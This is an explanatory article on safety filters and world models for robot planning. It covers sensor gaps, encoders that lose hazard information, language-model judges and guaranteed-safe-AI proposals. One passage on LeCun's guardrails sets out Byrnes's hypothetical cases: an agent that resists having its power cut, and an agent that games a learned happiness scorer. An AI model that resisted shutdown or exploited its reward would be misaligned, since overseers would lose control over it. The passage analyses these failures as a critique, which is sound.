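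A robot can use interactive prediction to choose a plan without depending on it for safety. In the corridor, it can move slowly to one side while it can still stop, and pass only once the person has moved to the other side. The merging car cannot do this, because braking after it enters the lane closes the gap faster. It has to allow for the slow driver before it merges, and wait for a gap of more than 16 m.

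## Hazards that the check cannot register

The merging car can allow for slow drivers because its designer knew that reaction times vary. But a check can't protect against a hazard that never enters its computation. The sensors may not measure the hazard, the encoder may drop it from the latent state, or the designer may not have written a constraint for it. The robot can then do damage even if the model's predictions are all correct.

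### Acting on a best guess

Suppose a kettle hides the spoon, and there is a 20% chance that it also hides a glass. A straight reach takes 1 second and breaks the glass if there is one. A path over the top takes 1.8 seconds and clears any glass. The arm can also take 0.5 seconds to look behind the kettle with its wrist camera before it chooses a path. The penalty for a plan is its time in seconds, plus 20 if it breaks a glass.

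Many planners start every rollout from a single state, their best estimate of the true one. Here the best estimate is that there is no glass. From that state, the straight reach has a penalty of 1.0 and looking first has a penalty of 1.5, because the simulated camera can only confirm this estimate. Such a planner never chooses to look first, however large the penalty for breaking a glass.

*Belief-space planning* starts from a belief instead, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

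b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the action changes the state. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. With a camera that always detects a glass, the plans have these expected costs:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reach straight | 1.0 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.0 |
| Go over the top | 1.8 |
| Look, then choose a path | 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.66 |

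Looking first is now the best plan, because the arm can act differently depending on what the camera shows. A planner that accounts for the 20% but commits to one fixed sequence of movements would move the arm over the top. That is safe, but the planner would still have no reason to look, because the image could not change the movements.

The value of looking depends on the sensor. If the camera misses one glass in ten, the third plan costs 2.04 and going over the top is better. An image that shows no glass would still leave a 2.4% chance that one is there. If a constraint limits the risk to 1%, the arm would need a second such image. That would lower the chance to 0.25% if the two images fail independently, which they probably don't if they are taken from the same angle.

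This kind of planning requires much more computation because the planner must simulate every possible observation and the best response to each. With five actions and two possible observations per step, a ten-step plan has 10¹⁰ branches, and a camera can produce far more than two images. Practical planners therefore sample a few observations or look only a few steps ahead. The belief also covers only what the state includes. A planner that allows for a hidden glass cannot plan to check whether a pan is hot if its states don't include temperature.

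### Heat and hidden contents

An engineer who defines the state by hand can include temperature as a variable even when no sensor measures it. A world model learns its latent state from observations, so that state may omit a quantity that the observations do not reveal. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two such cases on a Franka arm.

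In the first test, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. The task policy left the pan where it was, so only the safety filter could prevent overheating. A filter that received colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that received only colour images failed to lift it in 17.

An ordinary accuracy test could have missed this weakness. From the encoded colour images, a simple classifier labelled 87% of moments correctly as safe or overheated. But most moments were safe, and its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues instead estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label Y an observation X removes:

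I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before the observation, and H(Y | X) is what remains after it. Colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images about 80%.

Even this measure can miss a hazard that becomes visible only after the damage is done. In the second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, but they did not show whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that did cause a spill, the colour-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

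Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of the movements that cause spills. To achieve this, the colour-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. With the touch sensor, the threshold was 24%. The robot poured in these shares of 50 trials:

| Filter input | Bottle full | Bottle empty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 14% | 18% |
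| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration kept spills close to the target for both filters. The colour-only filter did this by blocking most movements, including 82% of the harmless ones with an empty bottle. A belief-space planner might first lift the bottle slightly to weigh it, but only if its model treats the contents as unknown and predicts how heavy a full bottle would be.

A sensor can also help if the robot has it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour images, then ran the model's filter on colour images alone. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images still revealed little about the temperature. It had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but not when to lift. It lifted the pan earlier than the filter with an infrared camera did, and at much more variable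 temperatures. Lifting early does no harm if the wax may stay solid, but it would spoil a task that requires melting the wax.

In both tests, the researchers knew which quantity the camera would miss and could buy a sensor for it. They acknowledge that such gaps are harder to identify in more complex surroundings.

### What the encoder discards

A camera can show a hazard clearly without that information reaching the filter. Mootz and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated maze with a randomly placed block, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The world model's encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that show the block. The filter checks each group of five pushes and brakes the ball if it classifies them as unsafe.

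The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, the ball, the goal and the proposed action were the same, but the block's position differed so that the action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The encoder gave the two scenes almost identical latent states, typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The filter treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

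A better filter on the same latent states would face the same obstacle. Let g(s) be the observation that the sensors produce in state s, so that the latent state is enc(g(s)). A filter is some function r of the latent state and the action. If two states s and s′ have the same latent state, then

r(enc(g(s)), a) = r(enc(g(s′)), a)

for every action a. If the action is safe in s and unsafe in s′, the filter is wrong about one of them. The proof makes no assumption about r, so it covers a larger classifier, a reachability value and a control barrier function alike. It assumes only that the filter receives nothing except the latent state and the action.

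If g(s) and g(s′) are equal, every encoder produces the same output for both. A second encoder that receives the camera images can therefore recover the block but not the temperature of wax, which doesn't affect the images.

The proof requires identical latent states, but the two scenes in each pair had very slightly different ones. A classifier could in principle magnify this difference, but the trained one did not. Its scores for the two scenes in a pair never differed by more than 0.00016.

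Mootz and colleagues compared this filter with two alternatives. One adds safety labels to the training of the world model. The other leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters to accept 2% of unsafe actions:

| | World model's latent state | Trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
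| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Actions unsafe because of the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The first filter met its 2% target while accepting more than 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. Walls caused most of the other hazards, and the filter caught enough of those to keep the average low. An engineer who checked only the calibrated rate would not have noticed that the filter did not account for the block.

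With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. Without a filter, 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The planner touched walls more often with the separate encoder than with the other two filters, which stopped the ball before it reached most goals. The goal figures cover only the 109 of 150 runs in which the block did not cut off the goal. In these runs, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, which separated 79% of the scene pairs and refused 19% of safe actions.

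The separate encoder's advantage comes only partly from keeping the information. When the researchers gave the small classifier the true positions of the ball and block, it still refused 26% of safe actions, a higher share than with the separate encoder. The encoder probably also puts the information into a form the classifier can use more easily. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the size of the advantage may differ in other settings.

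Mootz and colleagues find such losses before a robot moves by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. They measure the *overlap*, the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject an unsafe action only by rejecting the whole cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it must reject to catch every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. Because smaller cells lower the overlap, it is useful for comparing encoders but a poor guide to how often a trained filter will reject actions.

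If engineers can measure how much safety varies among true states that share a latent state, they can add a margin to cover the variation. Mootz and colleagues take this margin, called the *fiber defect*, from *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an earlier paper by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian. If one latent state covers clearances from 1 to 5 cm and the filter uses 5 cm, it must require an extra 4 cm. Computing the margin requires the true states, which a robot working from images does not have.

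### The vase that no constraint mentions

Suppose the model correctly predicts that a plan will make the arm's elbow knock a vase off a shelf. The planner minimizes the time needed to reach the spoon, subject to the constraint that the gripper stay at least 2 cm from the glass. The predicted image shows a broken vase, but the program doesn't test for one, so the planner chooses the plan because it is fast and satisfies the constraint.

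A designer who thinks of the vase can write a constraint for it by hand. Engineers can inspect and test such a constraint, and sometimes prove that a controller satisfies it. To cover unlisted objects, the designer could forbid contact with anything except the spoon. This rule would protect the vase, but it would also stop the arm from pushing a cloth aside, and it would not stop water from dripping onto a laptop.

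A learned failure classifier, like the one Nakamura and colleagues trained to recognise spilled sweets, covers only the kinds of failure that people have labelled and a camera can show. What counts as a failure may also change with the task. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a robot that must sweep objects into an area of the table it previously had to keep clear. Their filter, AnySafe, can adapt to this change, but only if somebody thinks to supply a picture of the new failure.

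A language model can judge outcomes against an instruction in ordinary words. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, present such a system, called FOREWARN. It chooses among movements in five steps:

1. An imitation policy proposes 100 movements.
2. The system groups them into six typical ones.
3. A world model predicts the latent states that each of the six would lead to.
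4. A language model with 11 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues trained further for this purpose, turns each prediction into a description such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same language model compares the descriptions with the instruction and picks a movement.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on a real arm that had to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps or put a fork into a bowl. They compared it with a classifier that predicts success directly from the latent states. Then they changed the instructions. In the cup task, for example, the new instruction mentioned oil on the handle, so the robot now had to grasp the rim. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

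| Method | Instruction | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Original | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Failure classifier | Original | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| FOREWARN | Original | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Policy alone | Changed | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Failure classifier | Changed | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| FOREWARN | Changed | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The classifier did as well as the language model while the meaning of success stayed the same. Once that meaning changed, it did worse than the policy alone because it kept selecting the grasps that used to be right. It never receives the instruction, so it could not adapt. A more demanding comparison used a language model that picked movements directly from the latent states without describing them first. It succeeded only 30–40% of the time with the changed instructions, which suggests that the written descriptions mattered.

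These tests do not show that a language model would protect the vase, because every changed instruction stated the new requirement. Nobody tested whether the model would avoid damage that the instruction did not mention. It might, since people often write about broken vases. But it chooses based on descriptions, and Wu and colleagues trained it to describe details of the robot's own movement. If a description mentions the handle and omits the vase, the proof about encoders applies to the text too, and the final step cannot recover the missing information.

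The descriptions were also wrong in 13% of cup cases and 25% of bag cases. When Wu and colleagues replaced the world model's predictions with encodings of what really happened, the descriptions were still wrong in 8% of cup cases and 23% of bag cases. They nevertheless attribute the whole system's failures mainly to the world model.

FOREWARN also picks the best of six movements even if all six are harmful. Wu and colleagues leave detecting when none is suitable to future work. Each choice takes 3.7 seconds, which is too long to check every motor command.

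### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who worked on world models at Meta and New York University, argues that agents that plan can be safe by design. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts them with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) describes the goal as systems that are "steerable and safe". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe, much as careful engineering and regulation did for aeroplanes.

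The guardrails are terms in the cost function that the agent minimises when it plans. Engineers can inspect them, and the agent applies them to every predicted outcome before it acts.

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the relevant passages of LeCun's 2022 paper. In LeCun's design, a module that training cannot alter computes a single number, the agent's "discomfort", for the present state or a predicted one. Because benefits and guardrails both count toward this number, a large enough benefit can outweigh a guardrail unless the designer makes the guardrail a constraint.

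A fixed module still cannot detect a hazard that its inputs don't reveal. LeCun's paper lists extreme heat among the "easily-recognizable" dangers, but a colour camera was not enough to recognise overheated wax. The paper also proposes measuring dangerous temperatures directly, which would solve this problem. The encoder can also lose information about a hazard. The world model that lost the block in the maze follows a design by Toso, LeCun and colleagues. A guardrail computed from its latent states could not have steered the ball around the block. The separate safety encoder shows that a designer can avoid this loss once the hazard is known and labelled.

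Byrnes objects that nobody knows which guardrails to write for a highly capable agent. LeCun suggests cost terms for hunger, pain and curiosity, among others. But an agent whose cost rises as its battery drains has a reason to prevent people from cutting off its power. To encourage kindness, LeCun suggests rewarding the agent when people nearby are happy. Byrnes supposes that engineers would train a network to score happiness from video, and points out that the network might give a high score to people strapped to beds on a heroin drip. The agent could also search for images that fool the network.

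Byrnes admits that he is guessing how LeCun would turn a few brief remarks into code, and his examples concern agents far more capable than a robot arm. His point about searching for errors has more direct support, since planners already find plans that exploit a world model's mistakes. A guardrail that is itself a trained network has its own mistakes for the search to exploit. LeCun's proposal therefore specifies where to put a safety rule, but not how to write one that covers enough hazards and withstands the search.

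### A proof about the model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a stricter standard for AI systems in general. They want developers to provide three things:

- a *world model*, which here means any mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, whether or not it is learned
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
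- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, relative to the world model

For the cart that rolls towards a wall, the world model is two equations, the specification is d ≥ 0, and the shifted-plan argument supplies the proof. That proof holds only relative to the world model, so it does not cover a cart whose worn brakes are weaker than the equations assume.

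Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. On their scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, and models verified against the laws of physics are near the top. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7, and FOREWARN's instructions, which a language model interprets, would be at level 2. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier that can at least report after a finite time how much it has not yet covered.

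A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The guarantee then weakens with every step, as does the earlier bound on the risk that a rollout can miss. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but they may still be false.

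To account for people, they suggest including a set of possible behaviours in the model and having the verifier check all of them, including the slow reactions that the merging car has to allow for.

This approach can expose a missing sensor. If the model includes the wax's temperature as an unknown, the verifier cannot prove that leaving the pan on the hotplate is safe. The engineers then know that the robot needs a thermometer or has to lift the pan early. If the model omits the temperature, the proof may succeed even though the wax burns.

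The encoder is a problem whenever the robot works from images, because someone has to connect the terms of the specification to what the camera records. Dalrymple and colleagues allow trained networks inside a logical formula to make this connection. If such a network omits the block, the proof applies to a scene without it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) calls for learned models that are open to formal analysis, and cites work that measures the error of a learned abstraction. That measure would detect the missing block only if it reflected safety. In the maze, the planner reached 72% of its goals with latent states that did not contain the block.

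A proof that a system meets its specification cannot show that the specification is incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. If the specification does not mention a vase, a model that omits the vase still meets this requirement, and a robot that breaks it still meets the specification. Their outline for a household robot includes the condition that "no harm comes to humans" but has no rule about damage to objects. The outline is only a brief illustration, and they acknowledge that specifications become much harder to write as tasks become more open-ended.

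They suggest using AI systems to propose specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate protects only people, while another also forbids breaking objects. Before the robot enters the room, a search for disagreements could produce the scene with the vase, and the owner could decide which candidate is right. This works only if at least one candidate covers the vase.
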